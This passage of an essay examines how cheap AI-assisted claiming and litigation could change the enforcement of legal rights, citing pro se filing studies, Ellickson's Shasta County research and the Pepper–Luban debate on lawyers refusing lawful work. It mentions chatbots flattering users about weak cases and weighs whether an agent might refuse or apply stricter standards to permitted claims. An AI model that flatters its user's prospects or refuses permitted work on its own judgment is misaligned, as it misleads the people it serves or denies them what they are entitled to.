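How violations are counted also matters when private people sue, and the sums can be much larger. Illinois lets people sue companies that collect their fingerprints without the required notice and consent, for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per reckless one. White Castle had its employees scan their fingerprints to see their pay records. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held that every scan was a separate violation. The company estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to as many as 9,500 current and former employees. The court replied that judges had discretion to award less, and suggested that the legislature reconsider the law. In 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery for repeated scans.

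The Illinois law provides for statutory damages, which a claimant can recover without proving a loss. Legislatures often use them where the actual loss is too small, or too hard to prove, to justify a lawsuit. For example, US law lets the recipient of an unlawful marketing call claim 500 dollars, even if the call caused only a minute's annoyance. Much of that sum is there to make claiming worthwhile. If an agent can log the calls, identify the caller and prepare each claim for a dollar, a much smaller sum would be enough. But the recipient is still entitled to 500 dollars, and an agent limited only by the entitlement boundary may claim it for every call.

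Under copyright law, these entitlements can become very large. American courts can ordinarily award between $750 and $30,000 for each work infringed, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Suppose a million people have each illegally copied 100 songs. At $750 a song, they would owe $75 billion in total, although each song might sell for about a dollar.

Between 2003 and 2008, record companies pursued about 35,000 people in the United States for infringing copyright by sharing music, and most of them settled. Jammie Thomas-Rasset refused and went through three trials over 24 songs. In 2012 an appeals court set the damages at $222,000, or $9,250 per song. The companies pursued only a small fraction of the people who shared music, partly because each case needed investigators and lawyers. AI agents could do much of that work, which would let companies enforce the same statute against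 many more people.

Copyright owners already use automated systems to request the removal of online material. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, an online host that receives a valid notice of infringement must promptly remove the material or risk losing its protection from liability. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), by Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield, examined a sample drawn from 108 million removal requests, nearly all of them sent to Google's web search over six months. Of the sampled requests, about 4 per cent targeted material that clearly didn't match the copyrighted work, and about 28 per cent were of questionable validity.

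At the 4 per cent error rate, a firm that sends 50 notices a year will send two bad ones, while 108 million notices will include more than four million bad ones. The entitlement boundary excludes these mistakes, at least in principle, because nobody is entitled to have a stranger's lawful video removed. It permits all the correct notices, including those against copying too trivial for anyone to have noticed before. Robohub reports that Surden, who moderated the discussion of the speeding experiment, concluded from automated takedowns that appealing should be as easy as taking material down.

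Some laws need more private enforcement. *Enforcing Privacy Law* (Solove, 2026) argues that private lawsuits are essential because government penalties are too light and too rare to stop companies from profiting by violating privacy law. AI agents could make such lawsuits affordable for people with small losses. The main danger is claims that pay far more than both the harm done and the amount needed to deter it, because these are worth filing for the money alone.

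### Would perfect enforcement be better?

Detecting breaches is also getting easier. *Smartphone-Based Method for Automated Speed Enforcement* (2026) describes a system that uses a phone to estimate a vehicle's speed, identify the vehicle and report it automatically. Bryant Walker Smith, a professor of law and engineering quoted in Stanford CIS's *Are robot cops the future of efficient, bias-free policing?*, expects connected sensors to allow "far more aggressive public and private enforcement". One resident might monitor a street all day by placing a phone at the window and having an AI agent file the reports.

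In *The Future of the Internet* (2008), Jonathan Zittrain examined the perfect enforcement made possible by devices that their makers can still control after selling them. In 2006, for example, a federal judge in a patent case ordered the satellite company EchoStar to disable video recorders already in customers' homes, although an appeals court suspended the order. Zittrain argued that this kind of enforcement can apply a mistaken or unjust rule everywhere before people can resist it. Imperfect enforcement lets the public see how a rule works in practice and object before it reaches everyone.

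The legal scholars Roger Brownsword and Karen Yeung raise a related worry about technology that makes breaking a rule impossible. Brownsword argues that it takes away people's chance to do the right thing out of a belief that it is right. Yeung adds that designers can't foresee every case, so a rule built into a machine will sometimes block harmless conduct, with no official there to make an exception. Hartzog also considered perfect prevention worse than perfect enforcement when he presented the speeding experiment. A driver rushing a sick child to hospital can break the speed limit and explain later, but not if the car is built so that it can't exceed the limit.

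Kolt worries about the political effects of perfect enforcement, which could suppress civil disobedience and punish people before they can get their challenge to a law heard. For example, thirteen American states still had laws against gay sex when the Supreme Court struck them down in 2003. Many gay people had lived openly in those states for years, and full enforcement would have made criminals of many of the people best placed to argue for repeal. Kolt also warns that companies could direct their agents to enforce some laws and ignore others to suit their business interests.

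These arguments are strongest for criminal law and political speech. They give little support to a company that overcharges its customers, since nobody needs to get away with overcharging in order to campaign for better billing law. Schneier and Penney (2023), in *AI and Microdirectives*, similarly would allow automated enforcement by personalised legal processes only where it is less likely to discourage people from exercising fundamental rights, as in routine government administration.

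Another strong argument for fuller enforcement is that officials don't distribute leniency equally. In Florida, fines rise once a driver is 10 miles per hour over the limit, so officers often write down 9 as a favour. Mother Jones' *New Study Says Florida Traffic Cops Are Biased* (2017) reports that 35 per cent of white drivers got this discount, compared with 25 per cent of black and Hispanic drivers. A camera that recorded the true speed would give nobody the discount. The laws against gay sex were open to the same abuse, because officials can still choose whom to punish under a law they rarely enforce.

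Fuller enforcement can also save lives. *Smartphone-Based Method for Automated Speed Enforcement* cites research in which fixed speed cameras reduced fatal and injury crashes on major urban roads by 47 per cent. Seattle's programme reported 18 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians or cyclists at its camera sites. Drivers sometimes slow for a camera and speed up after it, which suggests that continuous monitoring would prevent more crashes than isolated cameras do.

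Hartzog and colleagues divide enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action. As a compromise, they argue that a government that automates one stage should preserve inefficiency and human judgement in another. For example, cameras could record every speeding car while officers decided which drivers to fine. An officer could then still excuse the driver with the sick child. But this would also preserve the kind of discretion that Florida's officers used unequally, and no officer would review the footage before a private claimant's agent made a claim.

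Legislatures could make leniency more equal by writing it into the rules. A published tolerance of 5 miles per hour would apply to every driver, although many would treat it as the new limit, as the factories might with 0.075. Lawmakers could also reduce penalties as detection improves, for example by cutting the 200-dollar speeding fine to 10 dollars once cameras catch everyone. Illinois made a change of this kind for fingerprint scans, but only after a court exposed a company to billions of dollars in damages. Until a legislature acts, an agent that files every valid claim will collect sums that lawmakers set when they expected few people to claim them.

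## When suing becomes cheap

The right to sue has been more expensive to use than most rights, and its use is better recorded. Filing a civil case in US federal court costs $405, but the fee is often the smaller obstacle. The plaintiff must also show that the court has power to hear the case, state enough facts to survive an early motion to dismiss, and follow procedural rules that vary with the type of case. Most people need a lawyer for this, and the lawyer may cost more than the claim is worth. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, anyone with an internet connection has been able to get much of the drafting done for almost nothing.

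### How grievances used to disappear

William Felstiner, Richard Abel and Austin Sarat described the steps to court as naming, blaming and claiming in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (1980). A person first has to recognise an injury, which someone living downwind of a nuclear test site may not do until a doctor finds the cancer. The person then has to hold somebody else responsible, and finally ask them for a remedy. People drop out at every step because they don't know their rights, blame themselves or want to avoid trouble.

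A survey of American households from the same period, by Richard Miller and Sarat, measured the later steps for problems worth at least $1,000. For every 1,000 grievances, people made 718 claims, and 449 of those became disputes because the other side rejected all or part of the claim. Only 103 of the 1,000 grievances were taken to a lawyer, and 50 went to court. People who believed they had suffered discrimination gave up much earlier. Out of 1,000, only 294 complained to the person responsible and 8 went to court.

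An AI agent can help at each of these steps. It can tell a tenant that a charge was unlawful, write the demand and draft the lawsuit. If half of the survey's 449 disputes had reached court, there would have been four and a half times as many lawsuits, with nobody treated any worse.

### What the cost of suing kept out

Whether such growth is good depends on which cases the cost of suing had been keeping out. Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser explained in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (1982) how an obstacle can be useful in welfare programmes. A government often can't tell who really needs help, so it may do better to put every applicant through an "ordeal", such as a long queue or a tedious form. The time in the queue is wasted, but people who would gain little won't bother, which leaves more money for the rest. This works only if the ordeal is easier to bear,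 relative to the gain, for people in need than for others.

Courts have a similar problem, because a judge can't tell a good claim from a bad one without spending time on it. If plaintiffs know how good their own cases are, those with strong cases should be more willing to spend weeks on the paperwork.

But the cost of suing responds to the size of a claim as well as its merit. Suppose that a person sues when

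p × A > c

where p is the chance of winning that the person expects, A is the amount at stake and c is the cost of suing. At a cost of 3,000 dollars, a cleaner with an 80 per cent chance of recovering 2,000 dollars in unpaid wages stays at home, because the claim is worth only 1,600 dollars. Someone with a 5 per cent chance of winning 100,000 dollars sues, because that claim is worth 5,000. If an agent cuts the cost to 100 dollars, the cleaner can sue, but so can someone with a 5 per cent chance of winning 2,500 dollars. None of these people has to count the defendant's costs or the judge's time.

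The cost also varies with who is suing. Marc Galanter, in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), distinguished "repeat players", such as insurers and finance companies, from "one-shotters", such as an injured driver who may go to court only once. A finance company writes its contracts with later lawsuits in mind, keeps specialists ready and files the same paperwork thousands of times. It can also settle the cases it might lose and fight those likely to produce a favourable rule. If a suit costs the company 100 dollars and its customer 3,000, a claim worth any amount between the two is worth pursuing for the company but not for the customer.

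Between 2013 and 2017, Britain deliberately made suing more expensive by charging up to £1,200 for an employment tribunal claim. Claims fell by about two-thirds, but the share that succeeded did not rise, which suggests that the fees deterred good claims as much as bad ones.

### The rise in American federal courts

The fullest evidence on AI comes from Shah and Levy (2026). *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* covers more than 4.5 million federal civil cases from fiscal 2005 onwards, excluding prisoners' cases, and matches them with 46 million entries from court dockets, the running lists of what the parties and the judge file in each case. The paper uses self-representation ("pro se" litigation) as a measure of how easily people can get into court without paying a lawyer.

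| Fiscal year | Self-represented cases | Share of civil cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022, yearly average | 23,210 | about 11% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% |

The number of cases with lawyers did not fall, so there is no sign that large numbers of people replaced their lawyers with chatbots. Almost all the growth in self-represented cases came from plaintiffs. They brought 39,167 cases in fiscal 2025, about twice the average for 2015 to 2022, while the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly. All but six states had more self-represented cases in fiscal 2025 than in any year before 2023.

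Shah and Levy expected AI to help most where producing the documents is most of the work. They divided 86 types of case into "simple" and "complex" according to how often people had represented themselves before AI. Civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination count as simple, and patents and product liability as complex. Among the simple cases, 63 per cent belonged to types for which the courts publish a standard complaint form, compared with none of the complex ones. The self-represented share rose sharply in simple cases and barely changed in complex ones.

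The docket figures complicate this a little, because people without lawyers seem to be bringing more cases of both kinds. Dividing the entries per court by the entries per case gives the approximate number of cases. By mid-2025, the number of self-represented cases had risen by about 88 per cent in the simple group and about 80 per cent in the complex group. The complex group started from a much lower number, so it contributed far fewer of the additional cases.

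Each case also creates more work than before. In the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases averaged 23.3 docket entries in their first 180 days, up 38 per cent from an average of 16.9 before AI. The number of these cases rose by about 87 per cent, so total entries per court rose by 158 per cent. Cases with lawyers also produced 23 per cent more entries each, perhaps because lawyers use AI too. Courts still resolved about the same share of self-represented cases within 180 days as they had before the pandemic.

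To see whether people were using AI, Shah and Levy ran 1,600 complaints through a commercial text detector, 200 from each year between 2019 and 2026. The detector flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. It flagged 1 per cent in 2023, 3.5 per cent in 2024, 10.5 per cent in 2025 and 18 per cent in early 2026. With only 200 complaints a year, the true figure for early 2026 could reasonably be anywhere from about 13 to 24 per cent. The sample includes lawyers' complaints, probably in too high a proportion, because lawyers, journalists and researchers upload most of the documents in the archive it came from.

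### Did AI cause the rise?

Shah and Levy say they have not identified a causal effect. Everybody with internet access got the same chatbots at once, so there is no group without AI to compare against. The only comparison is with earlier years, and something else may have changed at the same time. They argue only that the figures are hard to explain unless AI played some part.

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found much the same rise in about 2.8 million federal filings from fiscal 2008 to 2025. Self-represented plaintiffs' share rose from 11.3 per cent before ChatGPT to 16.9 per cent afterwards, and reached 22.3 per cent in the last quarter. The share was rising by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year before ChatGPT and by about three points a year afterwards. The increase was gradual, with no jump when ChatGPT came out, as one would expect if people learned over time what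 chatbots could do. Because the two studies rely on overlapping court records, their agreement is weaker evidence than if their data were independent.

The main rival explanation is financial hardship. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* notes that filings started to grow in 2021, two years before most people had heard of chatbots, and that American household debt had reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025. It also cites a 42 per cent increase in self-represented filings between 2008 and 2012, after the financial crisis. Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* gives a much smaller increase of nearly 13 per cent between 2007 and 2013. Both figures suggest that hardship can bring more people to court without lawyers, but both are smaller than the 52 per cent increase between fiscal 2023 and 2025.

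Hardship also explains the details poorly. People who fall behind on their debts usually end up in court as defendants, so a debt crisis should produce more self-represented defendants, but their number fell. Hardship should also lead more plaintiffs to ask the court to waive the filing fee. But according to *The New Pro Se*, the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3 to 35.9 per cent after ChatGPT's release.

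Georgetown Law's other explanation is that people were left to bring their own cases after the Trump administration dropped or weakened dozens of consumer protection cases and froze new civil rights litigation in 2025. This could account for some of the large increase in 2025, but not for the increase in fiscal 2024, which ended before the administration took office.

Georgetown Law also doubts the text detector, since nobody had tested it on legal documents and such tools often flag the writing of people whose first language isn't English. But the 800 complaints from before 2023 served as such a test, and the detector made at most one mistake, even though some of them presumably came from people writing in a second language. The detector may miss AI text that someone has reworded, in which case the true share is higher than 18 per cent.

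None of this shows that a particular lawsuit would not have been filed without AI. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts told Law360 Pulse that people now use AI to write everything, so finding it in complaints is unsurprising. Cohen-Sasson's figures imply that self-represented plaintiffs would have filed about a third fewer recent cases if their share of filings had not risen. But only about 14 per cent of the complaints they wrote without a court form had the marks of AI writing, after subtracting the rate from before ChatGPT. Much of the rise therefore comes from other causes, or from uses of AI that leave no marks, such as asking a chatbot whether one has a case.

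The federal court in Vermont is a clearer example of how AI can lead to new cases. It received about 45 self-represented cases a year before 2022 and 1,121 in fiscal 2024. Nearly all the new plaintiffs were immigrants asking the court to order the immigration service to decide their long-delayed applications. Shah and Levy found a popular online guide whose author had used Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot to write such a petition, then paid a freelance lawyer $150 to check it. Online groups recommended Vermont because its small court worked quickly. The chatbot was only part of the cause, because the plaintiffs also needed a delay to complain about and other people to tell them what to file.

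AI probably caused a substantial part of the rise, but nobody has measured how much. The evidence is about people who used chatbots to help them write. An agent that tracks deadlines, answers motions and files the papers itself would remove much of the remaining effort.

### Are the new cases worse?

Shah and Levy found little sign that self-represented cases became weaker after AI lowered the cost of suing. If the old cost had screened out weak claims, the newer cases should have been weaker on average. They compared how cases ended within 180 days, before and after AI. Judges dismissed about 60 per cent before and 63 per cent after. Settlements rose from about 20 to 23 per cent, outright losses fell from 19 to 13 per cent, and outright wins stayed below 1 per cent.

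By their counts, about 2,000 self-represented cases per quarter ended within 180 days before AI, with roughly 390 settling and 1,200 ending in dismissal. By the second quarter of 2025 there were over 4,000, with more than 900 settling and 2,500 ending in dismissal. The difference suggests that about a quarter of the additional cases settled and nearly two-thirds ended in dismissal. The additional cases did about as well as the earlier ones, which would be surprising if the cost of suing had been a good test of merit.

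A settlement doesn't prove that a claim was sound, however, because a defendant may pay to avoid the cost of a fight, and AI can raise that cost. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) quotes Kristin White, a lawyer for employers, who says that cases against self-represented plaintiffs cost about 10 to 15 per cent more to defend than typical employment claims, partly because the plaintiffs file so many motions. Another defence lawyer reported getting replies to her filings within an hour. The 180-day limit also leaves out slower cases, which may have different outcomes.

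Cohen-Sasson instead compared complaints with each other. He scored 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs, about civil rights and various federal statutes, for three features of AI writing: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. His main comparison used complaints filed since ChatGPT's release that plaintiffs had written without a form.

Complaints with high scores looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words against 4.4 for the others. But among the cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1 per cent of the high-scoring ones, compared with 53.6 per cent of the rest. More of the high-scoring cases also ended before the defendant answered (47.8 per cent, compared with 39 per cent).

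Several news reports add that plaintiffs who used AI won less often, 6.4 per cent of the time against 8.4 per cent. Those percentages cover only cases with a clear judgment for one side. Plaintiffs in the high-scoring group won just three of 47 such cases, so the difference could easily be chance. Counting only these cases also makes the win rate much higher than Shah and Levy's, which covers every classified case that ended within 180 days.

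The two studies' apparently conflicting findings on quality can both be right. If about 14 per cent of complaints have a dismissal rate 7.5 points higher than the rest, the overall rate rises by only about one point, which Shah and Levy could hardly have noticed. The complaints with high scores may also come from people who pasted in a chatbot's answer without much thought, while careful users go undetected.

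*The New Pro Se* suggests several reasons for the higher dismissal rate. American federal courts require a plausible account of what happened, and chatbots are better at citing law than at finding out the facts. People may also be filing cases that they would once have thought too weak to be worth the work. Finally, chatbots tend to agree with their users, which in the model above raises p, the user's estimate of the chance of winning, without changing the real chance. A lawyer who turns down a weak case lowers p, so a plaintiff who replaces the lawyer with a chatbot loses that check on weak cases as well as the one that the work of filing used to provide.

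Self-represented plaintiffs usually lost long before AI. The ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* cites research finding that they lost 96 per cent of the time between 1998 and 2017. Cases filed with AI's help can therefore be as good as earlier ones and still mostly fail.

### State courts and British tribunals

Shah and Levy expect a larger effect in state courts because these hear over 90 per cent of American civil cases, have simpler rules and usually charge lower fees. The first measurements came in November 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) describes a Stanford study of lawsuits in Santa Clara and San Francisco counties, which found signs of AI writing in more than a third of those filed in 2026, excluding debt collection. Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits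 Surged* (2026) reports that AI use rose most steeply among people without lawyers. The share of lawsuits with signs of AI writing is about twice the federal one, but the two studies detected AI text differently, and the Bay Area, with its many technology workers, is not very typical of the country.

In debt collection, Galanter's repeat players sue one-shotters in bulk. Georgetown Law reports that companies are also using AI to file these suits, and that a handful of companies bring most of the predatory ones, aiming to win by default when the defendant never responds. Cheap drafting might help more debtors respond. But it also lets a company sue over smaller debts, and the company can adopt the tool without persuading anyone else to try it.

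Newer federal figures are harder to interpret. eDiscovery Today's *A Spike in Pro Se Filings Is Not Leading to Success* (2026) reports 29,323 new self-represented cases in 2026 by May, more than in all of 2023. The federal court in Colorado expects its civil filings to double to 7,000 in 2026, but Focal News' *Colorado Federal Court Braces for 7,000 Civil Filings* (2026) attributes the increase to petitions from detained immigrants as well as to AI.

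In Britain, employment tribunals hear workers' claims against employers, such as those for unfair dismissal. They no longer charge a fee, so much of the burden of bringing a claim is the work of preparing it. Workplace Journal's *Employment tribunal caseload hits record high in 2025/26* (2026) reports that in the year to March 2026 the tribunals received 50,000 claims from individuals and disposed of 26,000, leaving 64,000 open. According to Thorntons' *Latest Employment Tribunal Statistics*, new claims rose 39 per cent from the year before and disposals fell 12 per cent. The Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal statistics quarterly, April to June 2026* (2026) records that in the following quarter new claims fell slightly but stayed above their level of a year earlier, and disposals were still declining.

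People disagree about the cause of the backlog. Irwin Mitchell's *Employment Tribunals in crisis* (2026) cites research by the Work Rights Centre, a charity, which denies that an unprecedented surge in claims is responsible. Labour Hub's *‘Four years for a hearing’* (2026) adds that the number of tribunal judges is 19 per cent below its 2022 level. On a rough calculation from the annual figures, the backlog would have grown by about 6,500 last year if claims and disposals had stayed at the previous year's levels. It grew by about 24,000. Additional claims account for about 14,000 of the difference and fewer disposals for about 3,500. The surge is not unprecedented, since Britain has had more claims in the past, but it explains most of last year's faster growth.

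No one knows how much of the surge is due to AI, because the official statistics don't record who used it. According to minutes of an October 2025 meeting of tribunal users, quoted in Mondaq's *Employment tribunal claims are rising rapidly*, AI has led to "overly complex claims, responses and applications" from people without lawyers. The minutes also mention a rise in whistleblowing and discrimination claims. AI could therefore be slowing the tribunals down even if it has not brought in many new claimants. The average claim that ended in April 2026 had taken 59.6 weeks, nearly three months more than a year earlier, according to Legal Futures' *Employment Tribunal backlogs hit new highs as receipts rise and disposals fall*.

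### Had people been content not to sue?

ArentFox Schiff's *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts* reports that some federal judges have called this trend an "existential threat" to their courts. In British Columbia, Justice Susan Griffin of the Court of Appeal warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to AI filings (Mach, 2026, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*). Congress sets the number of federal judges and has added few since 1990, and under current guidance, judges can't use AI to draft opinions. AI can therefore speed up plaintiffs' writing much more than judges' decisions.

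Supporters of wider access to the courts reply that there used to be few lawsuits because people could not afford to sue, so the low number is not evidence that they were content. *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs* (Colbert, 2026) describes self-representation as an economic decision for millions of Americans, who have no right to a free lawyer in civil cases. Georgetown Law objects to calling these people a burden when they have finally found help they can afford. Jennifer Bailey, a retired Florida judge quoted in Thomson Reuters' *The tool isn't the problem*, calls AI the first opportunity in her lifetime to improve access to justice at scale.

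The rise, to the extent that AI caused it, supports the reply, since satisfied people would not start suing just because drafting became cheaper. Some of the plaintiffs also seem to be new. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, 79 per cent of the complaints with high AI scores came from people who had not appeared there before, compared with 70 per cent of the others, so a few habitual litigants can't account for the high-scoring complaints. The rate at which the additional cases settle also suggests that some people with reasonable claims had not been suing before.

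One of the new plaintiffs is Nan Zhong, a software manager who believes that universities rejected his son because he is Asian American. Zhong told Law360 Pulse that he had approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations and found none to take the cases. He and his son used AI to draft their complaints, and one complaint has partly survived a motion to dismiss. But Zhong works at Google, and the people who sue with AI's help may not be those whom the old costs of suing hurt most. The fall in the share of plaintiffs with fee waivers also suggests this. Their number still probably rose by about 30 per cent, because the total number of plaintiffs grew faster than the share fell.

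The docket figures are the best evidence for the judges. A court that receives 158 per cent more entries has more to read, whatever the quality of the claims. American federal courts have so far kept up, at least judging by how long cases take. British tribunals have fallen behind, though they were already short of judges.

Much of what angers judges is conduct that litigants aren't entitled to engage in. In one case Strom describes, a man suing over the rights to single-letter internet domain names filed duplicate motions and repeatedly cited cases that did not exist. The judge ordered him to pay more than $66,000 of the other side's legal fees, and he then filed a 456-page appeal brief. Nobody is entitled to invent precedents or sue in bad faith, so an agent that kept to its principal's entitlements would have refused to do either. It would also have to assess the principal's case honestly,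 which a flattering chatbot does not do.

Cheap suing creates a less obvious problem with claims that are merely arguable. Wendel lets lawyers assert these claims in court because an opponent and a judge will test them, but the testing takes the opponent's money and the judge's time. A lawyer who files one doubtful claim after weeks of work can reasonably leave the decision to the judge. The work of drafting used to filter out some doubtful claims, though badly, and an agent that can file a thousand in an afternoon leaves that filtering to the judge. An agent could reasonably hold itself to the stricter standard that Wendel applies outside court, at least where judges are already far behind. Its principal would then sometimes lose a claim that a judge would have accepted, and the people least able to afford a second opinion would lose most.

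A stricter standard of merit would not have stopped the Vermont petitions, because each petitioner had an application that was really delayed, and a court could order the immigration service to decide it. An agent could have filed the same petition for everyone in the queue, and each person would have been entitled to file it. But unless the service decides more applications in total, each successful petition moves one person forward and makes the others wait longer, including those who never learned they could sue.

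## People who choose not to insist on their rights

Restraint, unlike friction, doesn't depend on how hard or expensive it is to make a claim. A landlord whose tenant is a month behind on the rent may put off evicting him because she feels sorry for him, would be ashamed of what the town would think, follows a local custom of waiting, or hopes to keep him for years. Cheaper eviction papers would not weaken any of these reasons. One way to tell restraint from friction is to ask whether the person would still hold back if the claim took no money, time, skill or effort.

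A worker who never claims his unpaid overtime because his employer would sack him fails this test, since he is held back by a threat of dismissal that his employer created. But to an observer his silence looks the same as the landlord's patience, which makes restraint hard to measure.

### Stray cattle in Shasta County

The best-known study of neighbours who ignore their legal rights is Ellickson's *Of Coase and Cattle* (1986), which later became part of *Order without Law* (1991). Ellickson looked at how landowners in Shasta County, in northern California, dealt with animals that strayed onto their land. Most of the county's countryside was "open range", where a rancher generally owed nothing if his cattle wandered onto a neighbour's unfenced land. But the county's elected supervisors could "close" the range in an area, and a rancher then had to pay for any damage his cattle did there, even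 if he had been careful. Because the supervisors had done this dozens of times, Ellickson could see whether changing people's rights changed what they did.

He did 73 interviews, mostly in the summer of 1982. Twenty-eight were with landowners, most of them near a boundary between open and closed range, and the rest were with people such as judges, lawyers, insurance adjusters and county officials. He checked what they told him against court files and aerial photographs.

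Every landowner had found someone else's animals on their land at least once, and they settled the matter the same way whatever the legal status of the range. Nearly everyone agreed that owners should control their cattle, and that a neighbour should put up with minor damage from an occasional stray. The neighbour would telephone, and the owner would apologise and fetch the animal. In most years, nobody in the county filed a lawsuit over straying livestock. An adjuster whose company insured most of the ranchers could not remember any rancher claiming for trespass damage in twenty years.

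Both sides showed this restraint. Ranchers on open range felt obliged to keep their cattle off a neighbour's grass, although the law mostly didn't require it. Landowners on closed range had a right to compensation but didn't ask for it. Ranchers also looked after each other's strays, sometimes for months, spending perhaps $10 to $100 on feed per animal. Even those who knew they could legally recover this money almost never did.

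Some of the people Ellickson studied didn't insist on their rights because, as he stresses, the law was expensive to learn and enforce. He met nobody, including lawyers, who knew all the trespass rules. A man he calls Larry Brennan lost six or seven tons of hay, worth $300 to $500, to the cattle of a rancher called Frank Ellis. Brennan didn't know he had a strong legal claim, and an AI agent could have told him so within a minute.

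Ellis then offered Brennan some hay from his own barn. Brennan refused, partly because he blamed himself for leaving the hay unfenced and partly because he preferred to have Ellis in his debt. Another rancher had to work hard to persuade a neighbour to accept money for a ruined corn crop. The cost of legal action can't explain these refusals, because accepting compensation takes no legal skill. They are therefore better evidence of restraint than the absence of lawsuits.

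When Ellickson asked landowners why they didn't pursue good claims, some gave answers like "I'm not that kind of guy", and others expected things to balance out in the long run. They shared water supplies, mended fences together and staffed the same volunteer fire department, so each kept a rough mental account of favours given and received. Karsten, in *Cows in the Corn, Pigs in the Garden*, criticises Ellickson for relying on a model of people as rational actors. Who is right matters for AI agents, because an agent that serves a rancher's long-term interests might work out that billing the neighbours is a mistake. But if the rancher holds back out of decency, the agent will not find that reason by adding up gains and losses, so someone has to tell it.

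The system also relied on threats. Residents gossiped about neighbours who let their cattle roam, and if that failed, some threatened to kill the animals. Killing them was a crime, but Ellickson learned of two people who had shot trespassing cattle. He considered fear of physical retaliation a major reason for the county's good order. A newcomer with few friends might have been better off with a cheap way to make a legal claim. Ellickson's sample was small and not random, and he thought it probably contained too many cooperative people.

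Only two of the trespass disputes he found in the area involved lawyers. In one, Doug Heinz kept three of Ellis's cattle for three months and sent a bill, which Ellis refused to pay. Heinz sued for $750, and Ellis countersued for at least $11,500, accusing him of shooting two cows. They settled for $400. By then, Heinz was campaigning to close the range that Ellis used.

### Leaving the decision to an agent

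A Shasta rancher could use cameras to read the brand on each stray and an AI agent to price the grass the animal eats and bill its owner. Since restraint doesn't depend on what a claim costs to make, cheaper billing should not by itself change the rancher's mind. But if he tells the agent once to collect whatever he is owed, he no longer decides whether to claim for each stray. He used to decide while an embarrassed neighbour apologised on the telephone, but the agent may send the bill without any such call.

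One household's agent could also lead other people to insist on their rights. Suppose two ranchers each lose $200 of grass a year to the other's cattle. If both claim in full, each pays and receives $200, so neither gains anything and they probably like each other less. But if only one claims, the other is $200 worse off each year and has good reason to start claiming too. So a custom of mutual restraint can end even though most people would have liked to keep it.

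An agent can avoid much of this by asking the principal before it makes a claim, and by mentioning that the neighbour fed two of the principal's own cows last winter. That works for a few claims a year, but a principal who gets forty such questions a week will probably start approving every claim without reading the questions.

### Should a helper refuse lawful work?

People often need help to use their rights, so how far they use them can depend on the restraint of possible helpers as well as their own. Luban and Wendel (2017), in *Philosophical Legal Ethics*, trace the modern debate about lawyers as helpers to a 1975 paper by the philosopher Richard Wasserstrom, who worried that the lawyer's role makes lawyers at best amoral in their dealings with everyone but the client. In one of Wasserstrom's examples, a client wants to disinherit her children because they opposed the Vietnam War. She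 is entitled to do it, but her lawyer thinks it is wrong.

Stephen Pepper, who invented the example of the factory and its ammonia, argued that the lawyer should write the will. Pepper (1986), in *The Lawyer's Amoral Ethical Role*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Law is a public good that is meant to increase people's autonomy, their freedom to live by their own choices.
2. Increasing autonomy is morally good.
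3. In a society with as much law as the United States, people often can't exercise their autonomy without using the law, for example to make a will or form a company.
4. Most people can use the law only with a lawyer's help.
5. A lawyer who helps a client to do something lawful is therefore doing good, and a lawyer who refuses on moral grounds puts the lawyer's choice in place of the client's.

If every lawyer screened clients in this way, lawyers would decide which lawful things people could do. *The Role of Attorney Conscience*, a more recent defence of amoral lawyering, restates Pepper's warning about rule by an "oligarchy of lawyers". Pepper still recommends a "moral dialogue", in which the lawyer tells the client what seems wrong with the plan and then lets the client decide.

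David Luban replied in the same journal with *The Lysistratian Prerogative* (1986), which defends everyone's right to withhold help from a project they think immoral. The title refers to Aristophanes' comedy *Lysistrata*, in which the women of Greece refuse to sleep with their husbands until the men end a war. Luban first separates the value of making a choice from the value of what is chosen. It is good that I decide for myself whether to lie to you, but it is still bad if I lie. Helping a client act autonomously may therefore also mean helping the client do wrong.

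Luban then argues that much immoral conduct is legal only because a law against it would be hard to write or enforce. Other people's unwillingness to take part prevents some of this conduct instead. Friends won't join in, employees object, and nobody will lend the money. Often nobody has to refuse, because a person who expects refusal drops the scheme almost as soon as they think of it. Luban sees no reason why lawyers should be the only people to give up the power to refuse.

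Pepper and Luban differ most over why the law leaves so many moral decisions to individuals. In *A Rejoinder to Professors Kaufman and Luban* (1986), Pepper complains that Luban attributes this to the difficulty of legislating instead of the value of freedom. Each explanation fits some permissions. Legislatures could easily stop parents from disinheriting adult children, as some countries partly do, so those that allow it have probably chosen to. But they could not sensibly punish every lie told to a friend. Luban's argument is therefore strongest for conduct that lawmakers would like to prevent but have no good way to.

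Pepper could answer that a lawyer's refusal differs from a friend's, because a person can usually carry on without the friend but may lose the use of the right if every lawyer refuses. Pepper also points out in his rejoinder that such screening would be arbitrary. A client thinking about helping a relative to die might ask a lawyer how prosecutors and juries treat such cases, and whether the client got an answer would depend on the morals of the lawyer they happened to consult.

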